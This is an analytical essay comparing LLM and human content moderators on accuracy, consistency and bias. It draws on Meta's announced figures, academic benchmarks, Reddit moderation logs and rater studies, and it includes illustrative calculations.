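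The March results are impressive, but they largely concern finding harmful content, which is a different skill from judging it. Software can scan far more posts than any team can read, so it could catch twice as much solicitation as the reviewers even if it judged each post slightly worse. The lower rate of mistakes is better evidence about judgement, but only if the AI and the reviewers judged similar posts, and Meta doesn't specify whether they did.

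The 13% figure is more relevant, but it is hard to interpret without the reviewers' error rate, which Meta's March announcements and its later statement don't give. If reviewers get 20 decisions in 100 wrong, a 13% reduction leaves 17.4 wrong, and a good second check could still help a lot. If they get 2 in 100 wrong, it leaves 1.74, and a second check could add little. The 13% is also an average, so if the solicitation figure still holds and counts towards it, the models' advantage must be smaller than 13% in at least one other category, and in some they may be worse than people.

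It is also unclear what Meta counts as a correct decision. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only after it has consistently performed better than current methods. A natural reading is that Meta treats the experienced reviewers' decisions as correct and scores both the AI and its ordinary reviewers against them. "Fewer mistakes than humans" would then mean fewer than ordinary reviewers, because the experienced reviewers would be right by definition. But Meta doesn't say this explicitly, and it gives no separate results for hard cases.

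Today's models are far stronger than those of 2023, but whether they are more accurate than human reviewers still depends on whether the reviewers are new contractors or veterans. In OpenAI's 2023 comparison, GPT-4 labelled content about as well as lightly trained moderators but less well than experienced, well-trained ones. *Watch Your Language* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 had error rates of 16–19% across different types of subreddit rule.

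It is also unclear which model the 13% describes. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November, Meta gave the Guardian the same two figures, 13% and 10%, as the results of its "latest tests". Either a new test happened to produce the same figures or Meta was repeating the old ones.

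Some Meta employees think the models are doing badly. Insiders told the Financial Times that the LLMs remove harmless posts or quietly hide them, and that Meta lacks good measures of their performance and is rolling them out too fast. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed. Harrison Dupré reports that one of them called human reviewers "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions. Meta rejects these criticisms.

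The complaints don't refute the 13% figure. At Meta's size, a system could make fewer mistakes than people and still make thousands of absurd ones a day, and employees who handle complaints would see mostly those. Employees whose colleagues are losing their jobs also have reasons to be critical. Still, they say the mistakes are concentrated in nuanced posts and in languages other than English, and an average over all content could easily hide that pattern. Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how well the systems judge posts in each language.

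The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* is fairly positive about the change, partly because AI can spare people some of the worst material and improve moderation in languages with few resources. The Board also wants Meta to collect more data, be open about its findings and accept independent oversight.

### Published comparisons

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work for Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. The videos were split equally among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers and models judged up to the first 60 seconds of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions,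 such as whether a video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" flagged the video.

The reviewers did clearly better than the models. The table shows the approximate number of mistakes on 1,500 videos, 823 of them unsuitable, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | F1 | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 16 | 25 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 154 | 16 | $56 |
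| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 44 | 140 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two best models, missed slightly fewer unsuitable videos than people did, but it wrongly flagged almost ten times as many suitable ones. Some of the models' mistakes were obvious. All six classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and two did the same with a video about a lawn care company titled "grass dealer". The models generally did worse in languages other than English, and Meta's employees complain of a similar problem.

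However, the scoring favoured the reviewers. The labels were the reviewers' own decisions, and a senior colleague checked a sample and corrected mistakes. When a reviewer and a model disagreed about a video the colleague hadn't checked, the reviewer automatically counted as right. In at least one correction, the colleague agreed with all six models, which had flagged a video featuring Dexter, a fictional serial killer, under death and injury. The reviewer had passed it.

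The scoring alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.98 and 0.91, but the gap has limited relevance to borderline content in 2026. Whether a video features alcohol is usually a question of fact, and the researchers did not report results for contested videos separately. The models tested are also far behind current ones.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's categories, with good agreement (kappa 0.81), and a third settled their disagreements. On 1,000 posts chosen at random, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 when it had the full policy, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22. It was right every time it acted, but caught only about one in eight of the unsafe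 posts.

This comparison doesn't really test Bluesky's human moderators, even though Bluesky scored much lower than the models. Software assigns six of Bluesky's nine main labels, including those for nudity and self-harm, and people assign the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats. A moderator may have read an unlabelled post and passed it, or no moderator may have seen it. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so a few posts can also change the scores a lot. The researchers agreed that 84% of another 1,000 posts, all of which Bluesky had labelled, were unsafe. On those posts, Bluesky's F1 was 0.91, and the best models scored 0.92 when they had the same full policy.

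Some research favours human reviewers without testing any. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) argues for a "human-first approach" after testing automated tools on a collection of ten labelled datasets. OpenAI's moderation tool had a macro-F1 of 0.77 and Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, had 0.74. The tools' ratings often differed from the labels, but a person's might have too. For example, both tools rated "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" as safe, which counted as an error because the collection labels it unsafe.

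### How a better average can hide worse decisions

Suppose that 95% of posts are easy and 5% are borderline. A model is right on 99% of the easy posts and 60% of the borderline ones. A reviewer is right on 96% and 70%. On 10,000 posts, they would make these mistakes:

| | Mistakes on 9,500 easy posts | Mistakes on 500 borderline posts | All mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95 | 200 | 295 | 97.1% |
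| Reviewer | 380 | 150 | 530 | 94.7% |

The model makes 44% fewer mistakes than the reviewer overall, a much bigger advantage than Meta reports, but it makes a third more on borderline posts. If the platform let the model decide the easy posts and the reviewer decide the borderline ones, together they would make 245 mistakes, fewer than either would alone.

To get this benefit, the platform has to know which posts are borderline. Sending a borderline post to the reviewer instead of the model prevents 0.10 mistakes on average, while sending an easy post adds 0.03. Human review helps only if more than about 23% of the posts in the reviewer's queue are borderline. If the queue were filled at random, only 5% of its posts would be borderline, and the reviewer would add more mistakes than they prevented.

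These accuracies are all invented, and the "right" answer on a borderline post depends on which reference label is used. But a platform could have numbers like these and truthfully announce that its model beats its reviewers. Finding out whether that advantage extends to borderline content requires testing people and models on contested posts.

### The disputed cases on Reddit

The Reddit study by Alipour and colleagues comes fairly close to such a test. From their 4.3 million logged actions, the researchers drew 1,000 cases from each of the 24 communities. Half were disputed and half were not, and within each half, equal numbers had ended in approval and removal. The logs stop in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so LLMs are unlikely to have influenced the moderators. These are the macro-F1 scores of all six models:

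| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot | Undisputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Every model did worse on cases disputed among people than on undisputed ones. Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough to solve them. They recommend sending such cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones.

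Part of the drop may come from how the researchers drew the sample. They balanced approvals and removals across all disputed cases, but not separately for disputes with and without a bot. Most disputes with a bot ended in approval, so the disputes among people in the sample probably ended mostly in removal. Macro-F1 falls when one outcome dominates, even if the model is no worse at the task. For example, a model that gets 61% of approvals and 61% of removals right would score 0.61 on an even mix, but 0.55 if 80% of the cases ended in removal.

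The models did badly even on undisputed cases, where a coin flip would have scored about 0.50. Model size hardly mattered on these cases, with the small Llama 8B doing about as well as Llama 70B and GPT-5 Mini. The comment and the community's rules may not have contained enough information to predict what the moderators did.

Some of the comments support this explanation. "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" begins one that people disputed and finally removed. It looks harmless, so the reason for removing it presumably lay in the thread, the author's history or a local rule. Alipour and colleagues measured the difficulty of such comments by training a classifier on the logs and checking how much the text helped it to predict the outcome:

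information from the text = log₂(probability of the actual outcome, given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

The second probability is one half when outcomes are evenly balanced, so this comment's score of −2.41 means that the classifier assigned the removal only about a 9% chance given the text. The score shows that one older classifier, RoBERTa-large, could not predict the removal from the comment alone. It doesn't prove that the case was inherently hard, because a moderator who had read the thread might have found the decision obvious.

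#### What the disputes were about

People disagreed on at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments and posts in the logs, or 8%. The headline figures are higher (578,251, or 13.5%) because they count actions, and each disputed case has at least two.

Alipour and colleagues report that 54% of disputed cases involved only human moderators, but this figure is probably the share of actions in disputed cases that people took. The researchers calculate it from actions, and it can't be a share of cases if, as they also report, a bot acted first and a person last in 87% of disputes. If a typical dispute of that kind consists of one removal by a bot and one approval by a person, half of its actions are human. Adding the 8% of disputes in which people acted both first and last brings the human share to about 52%, close to the reported 54%. For disputes among people only to account for 54% of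 actions, they would need to average almost 30 actions each.

On the more plausible reading, over 90% of disputes involved a bot, not nearly half as the paper states. Disputes among people would then affect only about 23,000 comments, or 0.6% of the total. This doesn't mean moderators agree 99.4% of the time, because most comments received only one action, and a dispute can arise only when somebody reviews a comment again.

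In most of the disputes, then, people are correcting crude software. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment in 95% of cases, and a person usually restored it. This is good evidence that word filters need human review, but not that LLMs do. A platform might fix many of these mistakes by replacing the filter with a better model. The models in this study would be a poor choice, since they scored at most 0.60 on disputes involving a bot.

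The disputes among people are more relevant, but they don't show that people judge hard cases better than models do. Since the last action counts as correct, a dispute with two actions always has one moderator who was right and one who was wrong. The moderators in these disputes were therefore right 50% of the time, close to Llama 70B's 0.51. A fair comparison would have a moderator from outside the dispute judge the same comments, ideally once with only the text and once with the whole thread.

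Llama 70B showed slight signs of sharing the moderators' judgement. On disputed cases, it agreed more often with longer-serving moderators, but the difference was only about three percentage points even when their experience differed greatly. Agreement varied more between communities, with typical rates from about 46% to 60%. A model that learned each community's habits might do better, as a new moderator presumably would.

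### Newer models on hard cases

Past decisions can help a model apply a community's rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that take instructions as an LLM does but return a choice or a probability rather than text. One benchmark pairs Reddit comments from the same discussion, one that broke a community rule and one treated as compliant. The models had to identify the broken rule or answer that there was none. Across the benchmarks, Jev generally chose better when it was also given similar earlier cases and their outcomes. With such cases, Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling violations from allowed content.

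Jev's improvement fits the idea that models do badly on Reddit partly because they lack local knowledge. But the benchmark accepts only one answer for each comment and doesn't single out the comments that moderators disputed.

Cases can be hard for a model simply because the rule is unusual. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 LLMs on 2,000 texts under rules that changed with the setting. A health forum might permit a frank sexual question that other sites would forbid, and an esports chat might allow most insults but not those about gender. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often failed to adjust when a rule permitted content they would normally treat as harmful. Many borderline posts depend on such exceptions, including Meta's exception for slurs that people use about themselves. The study did not test human reviewers, who might also find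 it hard to switch between four sets of rules. Its "difficult" category contains texts on which three LLMs disagreed, so it isn't a sample of cases on which people disagree.

Majumdar and colleagues examined Bluesky posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two open models from 2026, had labelled differently. Two of the researchers independently judged whether Gemma, Qwen, both or neither had made the better decision. Their kappa was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 between the annotators in the original labelling. When one model had called a post rude and the other safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision in just 40% of cases. The low agreement is partly due to the larger number of possible answers, but these posts do seem to be borderline for people as well as models. If a platform passed them to a human reviewer, another reviewer might well have decided differently.

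The only other evidence on 2026 models discussed so far comes from Omar and colleagues, who found that no model could replace a human rater on a hate speech dataset. Those raters, however, were giving their own opinions rather than applying a platform's rules. None of these tests compares a current frontier model with trained reviewers on the same contested posts, with the same policy and context. They give little support to the claim that the models' average advantage extends to borderline content, and not much more to the claim that people judge it better.

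### Which mistakes matter

A model that makes fewer mistakes may still make more of the more serious kind. On Bluesky, switching to Gemini 3.5 would mean fewer missed violations but more safe posts wrongly flagged. In the random sample, Gemini found about two-thirds of the unsafe posts, more than five times as many as Bluesky's own system. But 45% of the posts it flagged were safe, while Bluesky's system flagged no safe posts. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025. At the rate in the sample, Gemini would have wrongly flagged around 15 million of them, more than the 11.9 million labels Bluesky's moderation service issued for any reason in that period. The sample is small, so this is a rough estimate. Users would probably disagree about whether fewer threats would justify that many mistaken flags.

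Pooled averages can also hide poor performance on rare violations. In another part of their study, Dong and colleagues asked models to identify every violation in a text. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when the researchers pooled all violations, which gave common categories such as insults the most weight. Its score fell to 0.54 when every category counted equally, because it did much worse on rarer violations such as drug abuse and discrimination against disabled people. The same could be true of Meta's average of 13% fewer mistakes if Meta pooled its results in the same way.

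A platform could instead weight mistakes by the harm they do, for example by roughly estimating harm from how many people see a violating post. Meta did something like this when it reported that a new system had reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. But views are a poor measure of other harms. The decision about the ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge involved conversations that no other user could see, and it would have made no visible difference to an accuracy score calculated over millions of routine decisions.

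Even Meta plans to keep human reviewers for the decisions with the highest stakes, such as appeals by users whose accounts it has disabled and reports to the police. It also trained its models on reviewers' past decisions, and it checks new systems against its most experienced reviewers before deploying them. Meta could do all of this without the contractors who handle routine posts, but if it dismissed the experienced reviewers as well, it would lose the people it uses to tell whether its models are right.

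## Consistency: whether like cases get like decisions

A consistent process makes the same decision about the same post, and about posts that differ only in ways the rules treat as irrelevant. An accuracy score doesn't measure this, because it counts mistakes without showing how they are spread. A platform could remove one harmless joke in five at random, or it could remove every harmless joke of one type and no others. The number of mistakes might be the same, but users would experience them very differently. A consistent process can still be wrong every time. For example, a word filter that removes every comment containing "europoor" is consistent even if all of those comments are harmless.

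### Bias and noise

Statisticians divide error into bias, which leans in one direction, and noise, which scatters:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose a post deserves a severity score of 4 out of 10, and four reviewers give it 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their errors are −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the bias is 1. The mean squared error is 6, which is the sum of the bias squared (1) and the noise squared (5). A model that gives the post 6 every time has a bias of 2 and no noise, so its mean squared error is only 4, even though one reviewer gave the correct score and the model never does. But averaging reduces noise and not bias, so the average of the reviewers' scores is 5, which is off by 1, while the average of four runs of the model is still 6, which is off by 2.

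The formula also works for yes-or-no decisions, with 1 for removing a post and 0 for leaving it up. If reviewers remove an acceptable post 20% of the time, the bias is 0.2, so bias² is 0.04 and noise² is 0.16, which add up to the ordinary error rate of 0.20. Most of this error is noise, and a majority vote among enough independent reviewers would nearly always leave the post up. If reviewers removed it 80% of the time, the vote would nearly always remove it too.

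A platform can measure noise without knowing the correct decision, by sending the same posts through the process twice and counting how many decisions change. This is a big advantage with borderline content, where people dispute the correct decision.

### How often people repeat their own decisions

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked crowd workers to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, then to label them again two to eight weeks later. For the second round, half of the texts were switched from English to German or vice versa. The 22 workers who passed every attention check gave the same answer 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49), and 72.3% of the time on texts that stayed in the same language. By the formula that Gordon and colleagues used for slips, each worker departed from their usual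 answer in about 15% of judgements, assuming that nobody had permanently changed their mind. The most consistent worker repeated 91.6% of their answers. The least consistent repeated only 20%, so far below the 50% expected from random answers that a mix-up seems likelier than a change of opinion. The group's majority vote was more consistent than the typical worker, staying the same on 88.4% of texts.

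*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) used texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, which makes its experiment more relevant to borderline content. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 such texts as offensive or not, and when they repeated the task two weeks later, they gave the same answer 74.4% of the time. They agreed with each other 68.3% of the time, so a worker's answer matched another worker's almost as often as it matched their own earlier one. They were about as inconsistent when deciding whether one sentence implied another, so strong feelings about offensive language can't fully explain the inconsistency.

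The researchers hoped that having people judge the same texts more than once would separate two causes of disagreement. If people have different values, each should give the same answer every time, whereas if a text is unclear, everyone's answers should vary. But when experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, the categories did not match the pattern of people's answers. The experts also agreed little with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on the offensive language texts.

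Both experiments were small, and crowd workers with brief instructions may be less consistent than professional moderators with a detailed policy. In the hate speech study, Abercrombie and colleagues contrast their result with a kappa of 0.89 for closely supervised experts who labelled abusive language. Very few of the people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had measured whether raters repeat their answers, and researchers have not agreed on how long to wait before asking raters the same question again.

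Professional moderators also face pressures that a short experiment leaves out. A study of moderators in India, led by Tania Chatterjee, found that they routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15–20 seconds for each (University of Queensland, *Judgement call*, 2025). They handled quick cases first and left complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps while making it less visible took four, and moderators were more likely to remove it. The decision on a borderline post could therefore depend on how the platform had designed its interface.

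Quotas may also make moderators more consistent in an unhelpful way. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, an NRI Affairs article by the Indian study's researchers, describes how moderators may reduce long guidelines to a short list of clear violations. Such a list is easy to apply uniformly, but it leaves out the exceptions that matter in many borderline cases.

The evidence on mood and fatigue is mostly anecdotal. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said they were less willing to label tweets as hate speech on days when the whole world seemed too sensitive. Another had to leave the computer every half hour because the work was exhausting.

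There is better evidence that earlier posts affect later judgements. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024), 199 professional moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the familiar headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The effect is small. In a second experiment, moderators who had judged accuracy from the start were no more inclined to believe false headlines when they saw them again, which suggests a remedy.

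### Prompts and versions

An LLM has no moods, and if it judges each post separately, it has no memory of the previous one. Developers can also remove almost all of its randomness, so that it usually gives the same answer to an identical prompt.

However, small changes to the prompt can change a model's decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small open models after either rewording the policy or swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On a benchmark called Ethics, Gemma-2-9B at first flagged 26% of acceptable items and missed 6% of violations. Swapping only the letters changed those rates to 4% and 46%. Rewording the policy hardly affected Gemma, but on another benchmark it cut the share of acceptable items that Llama-3.1-8B flagged from 97% to 49%.

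Newer models may be steadier. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy, and 95–96% of decisions on random posts stayed the same throughout. But only about 27 in every 1,000 of those posts were unsafe, so more posts changed label at some point (40 or 50 per 1,000) than broke any rule. Some of those changes were presumably improvements, since a more detailed policy ought to alter some decisions.

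People are sensitive to presentation too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the share of tweets people labelled hateful or offensive depended on which of five versions of the labelling screen they used. A platform can keep its screens and prompts fixed, though, so this inconsistency matters most when it changes them.

Decisions can change when a platform upgrades its model or switches to a different one, as Meta did when it told staff to replace Gemini with Muse Spark. Users may then find that a joke they have made for years breaks the rules, even though the rules haven't changed. Before either change, a platform can run both models on the same set of past posts and have people review the ones where the decisions differ.

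*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes basing decisions on precedent, partly because minor changes in a policy's wording can alter an LLM's decisions. The system finds stored cases that resemble a new post and counts the labels of those that are similar enough as votes, so no LLM makes the final judgement. When the policy changes, the platform relabels the stored cases without changing the underlying models. Relying on precedent should make decisions more consistent, but a post may closely resemble a stored case and still differ in an important detail, such as who is using a slur about whom.

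### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining a classifier can change its decisions even if the rules, the training data and the model's design stay the same. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as an established model and tested them on four datasets. The versions gave conflicting decisions on 34% of posts. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

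The 34% figure overstates the problem for an individual user, because adding models to the comparison can only raise it. Two versions picked at random disagreed on about 8% of posts, which is a better estimate of how often a post would have had a different outcome if the company had used another seed. Where the versions disagreed, they typically split about 86 to 14, which is far from the coin flip to which Gomez and colleagues compare these decisions. The test posts were also unusually hard. The established model was only 58–68% accurate on three of the four datasets. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different classifier, at least two of 16 versions disagreed on 24% of posts, and a random pair disagreed on 7%.

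The versions disagreed more about posts that had divided human annotators, so people and models seem to find some of the same posts unclear. But the choice of seed also led the versions to disagree about posts on which the annotators had been unanimous.

A platform would normally deploy just one of these versions, which would make the same decision on the same post every time, so users would never see the disagreement. Random variation between versions becomes a fixed error in the chosen version, and the platform can't find it by running that version again. It could find the error by training several versions and comparing their decisions, and reduce it by using the majority decision.

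### Seven systems and the same sentences

Systems from different companies differ in much more than their random seeds. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared the moderation tools that OpenAI and Mistral offer to developers, Google's Perspective, and four general LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Platforms rarely disclose which models they use, but in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching considers it "highly likely" that large platforms use or are considering systems like these.

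The researchers generated about 1.3 million sentences from templates. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hateful phrases. Most also incited hostility, from mild suggestions of exclusion to specific calls for harm. The groups included races, religions and sexual orientations, but also social classes, levels of education, political camps and people with particular interests, such as animal rights activists. Some group names were slurs. Over a quarter of the sentences were positive or neutral, to test for false alarms. The researchers paired every group with the same hateful phrases so they could compare how a system treated identical statements about different groups.

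Each system scored the sentences for hate on a scale from 0 to 1. For the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool. The table gives six systems' average scores for hateful sentences about two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation tool | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
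| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's tool gave the lowest of these scores for "woke people" and the second highest for Christians, so the systems differ in more than overall strictness. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. The systems agreed more about hate based on sexual orientation, race or gender than about hate based on education, class or interests.

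Whether a tool flags a sentence depends on its threshold as well as the score it gives. OpenAI's tool seemed to flag a sentence once its score passed about 0.40, and Mistral's once it passed about 0.63. Mistral's higher threshold therefore offsets some of the gap between their scores.

Some of the largest disagreements were over sentences that combined a slur with praise, such as a claim that everyone in the insulted group is a great person. For slurs against Black people, Claude scored these sentences from 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's tool scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude seems to treat such a slur as hateful whatever surrounds it, while OpenAI's tool seems to give more weight to the overall sentiment. Two human reviewers could easily disagree in the same way if nobody had told them which approach to take.

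The LLMs weren't given a definition of hate speech either. Fasching and Lelkes left it out deliberately to see what each model would treat as hate speech. Their results show how much decisions can depend on the choice of model when a platform doesn't supply a definition. The differences would probably be smaller if the platform supplied its own policy. The study also measured disagreement rather than accuracy, its template sentences lack the slang and context of real posts, and all seven systems are now well behind the strongest models.

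Lelkes complains that technology companies decide what people may say "without any consistent standard". Companies may not need to share a standard, since a gaming forum and a professional network can reasonably have different rules. Inconsistent decisions are harder to defend within one platform, where a change of model could alter thousands of decisions even if the rules stayed the same.

### A thousand copies of one post

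Suppose 1,000 people post near-identical versions of a joke that the rules allow. Human reviewers each misjudge it 20% of the time, independently, so they wrongly remove about 200 copies, nearly always between 175 and 225. A model has a 20% chance of misclassifying this type of joke, and it removes either all 1,000 copies or none. Over many types of joke, both average 200 mistakes per 1,000 posts, so they are equally accurate.

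Real reviewers are not fully independent, because they share training, rules and shortcuts. If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is

√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 + 999*ρ*))

This is about 13 when *ρ* is 0 and 400 when *ρ* is 1, as it is for the model. A correlation of only 0.1 gives 127, so human mistakes can also come in large batches, as when two reviewers in a row followed Meta's instructions and removed the "drop dead" reply to Japan's prime minister. A real model may also be less uniform than the one in the example, because small differences between the copies could change its decision.

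Which pattern is worse depends on the harm. If the posts are instructions for making a weapon, and a single surviving copy is enough to do most of the damage, reviewers who miss 200 copies are almost as bad as a model that misses them all. The model is the better choice, because it has an 80% chance of catching every copy and the reviewers have practically no chance. But if the posts are jokes that members of a small community make about themselves, I expect most people would prefer the reviewers' mistakes, because losing 200 jokes is annoying but losing all of them could drive the community off the platform.

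Independent mistakes are easier for a platform to notice. If two reviewers judge every copy, they will disagree on about 320 of them, so the platform can see that something is wrong even if it doesn't know the right answer. Correcting the mistakes takes a lot of work, however, because people have to look at the posts again one by one. Even a majority vote of three reviewers on every copy would leave about 104 mistakes.

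Running the model twice would not reveal the mistake. Someone who reads the joke differently has to see it, perhaps a user who appeals or an auditor who checks a few removals. One copy may be enough to expose the mistake, and the platform can then correct the prompt or retrain the model and restore all 1,000 posts. This is a good reason to have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, including confident ones. Reviewers who see only the posts that the model is unsure about may never see a type of joke that it confidently misreads.

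Errors can also be correlated across platforms. Fasching and Lelkes want common benchmarks and standards to make systems more alike. This would make moderation more predictable, but if all platforms used the same model, they would all remove a joke that it wrongly flagged. Systems currently disagree, so a joke removed from one platform may stay up on another.

### Whether consistency is fairness

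Gomez and colleagues argue that arbitrary moderation is unfair even when the decision happens to be right. A judge who decides cases by coin flip violates people's rights whichever way the coin lands, and they think a removal that depends on a random seed does too. The argument has some merit. If a platform removes one user's post and leaves up an identical one, the user has a reasonable complaint even if the rules forbid both. The decision also doesn't help them work out what the rules are.

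However, the argument also counts against human reviewers. Chance often determines which reviewer handles a post, and crowd workers in both repeat experiments changed more than a quarter of their answers when shown identical texts again. Gomez and colleagues contrast models with human judges, who interpret rules and can disagree for good reasons. Some human disagreement is like that, but a moderator's mood is no better a basis for a decision than a model's random seed.

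Consistency isn't enough for fairness, because a uniform rule may ignore context that matters. Treating like cases alike also requires deciding which differences count. A platform that removed every slur would be consistent, but it would treat the drag queen in Greece exactly like someone shouting the same word at them.

Models can be too uniform, treating different cases alike. The four LLMs that Zhang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2, often flagged joking or quoted language as unsafe. They also often gave the same answer under two rules, one about intention and one about usable detail, when the correct answers differed. A test that only checked whether the models gave the same answer each time they saw the same case would not detect these errors.

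A platform could test for both problems with pairs of posts. Two posts that differ only in which politician they mock should get the same decision. Two posts that use the same slur, one as an insult and the other as a self-description, should get different decisions. A word filter would get the first pair right and the second wrong. A moderator with 15 seconds and a memorised list of violations might do no better, while one with time to watch the whole video could get both pairs right. If platforms don't give reviewers that time, human decisions will probably be noisier than a model's and no more sensitive to context.

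## Bias in human and model judgements

A consistent reviewer can still be biased. Bias can mean at least three things. The first is unequal error rates, when a process makes more mistakes on posts by or about one group than another. The second is a general lean towards removal or leniency, whoever the posts concern. The third is a political or cultural standpoint, when a reviewer follows one set of views about what is offensive and other reasonable people would decide differently. Researchers can measure the first two once they have reference labels, but a standpoint is harder to measure because it affects the labels too.

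Suppose a model checks 1,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In each set, 200 posts break the rules.

| | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals (of 800 allowed posts) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Missed violations (of 200 forbidden posts) | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

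The model is equally accurate on both sets, but it removes acceptable posts in African American English four times as often. Making it more lenient with everyone would keep more posts up in both sets, but might not close the gap.

It also matters whether a group wrote the posts or is their target. The same tool can silence gay users by removing too many of their posts and leave gay people unprotected by removing too few of the attacks on them.

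### How raters' backgrounds change their judgements

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people in the United States, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The sample deliberately overrepresented contested comments. The table shows how some of the raters' characteristics changed the odds that they would call a comment toxic, with the other characteristics held constant.

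| Rater | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Religion very important (compared with not important) | × 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | × 1.48 |
| Parent | × 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | × 1.13 |
| Conservative (compared with liberal) | × 1.02 (not significant) |
| Has seen others targeted | × 0.78 |

If a person would otherwise call a comment toxic 30% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.64 raises that to 41%. The researchers suggest that people who have seen others targeted may have become desensitised. If so, the effect could be larger among professional moderators, who see far more abuse than most users, but the study didn't test them.

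Conservatives and liberals flagged comments about equally often, but they may not have flagged the same ones, because leniency towards one kind of comment can offset strictness towards another. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts. Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44). People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs also rated these posts as less racist, and this association was stronger (−0.57). In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in African American English as *more* offensive and more racist than liberals did, though these associations were weaker.

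Raters' beliefs predicted their offensiveness ratings better than their race did. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, and both groups rated the anti-Black posts as highly offensive, at 3.59 and 3.85 out of 5. The raters gave personal opinions, and a detailed policy would probably narrow their differences. But Sap and colleagues note that racial bias also appears in some datasets whose raters were given detailed definitions.

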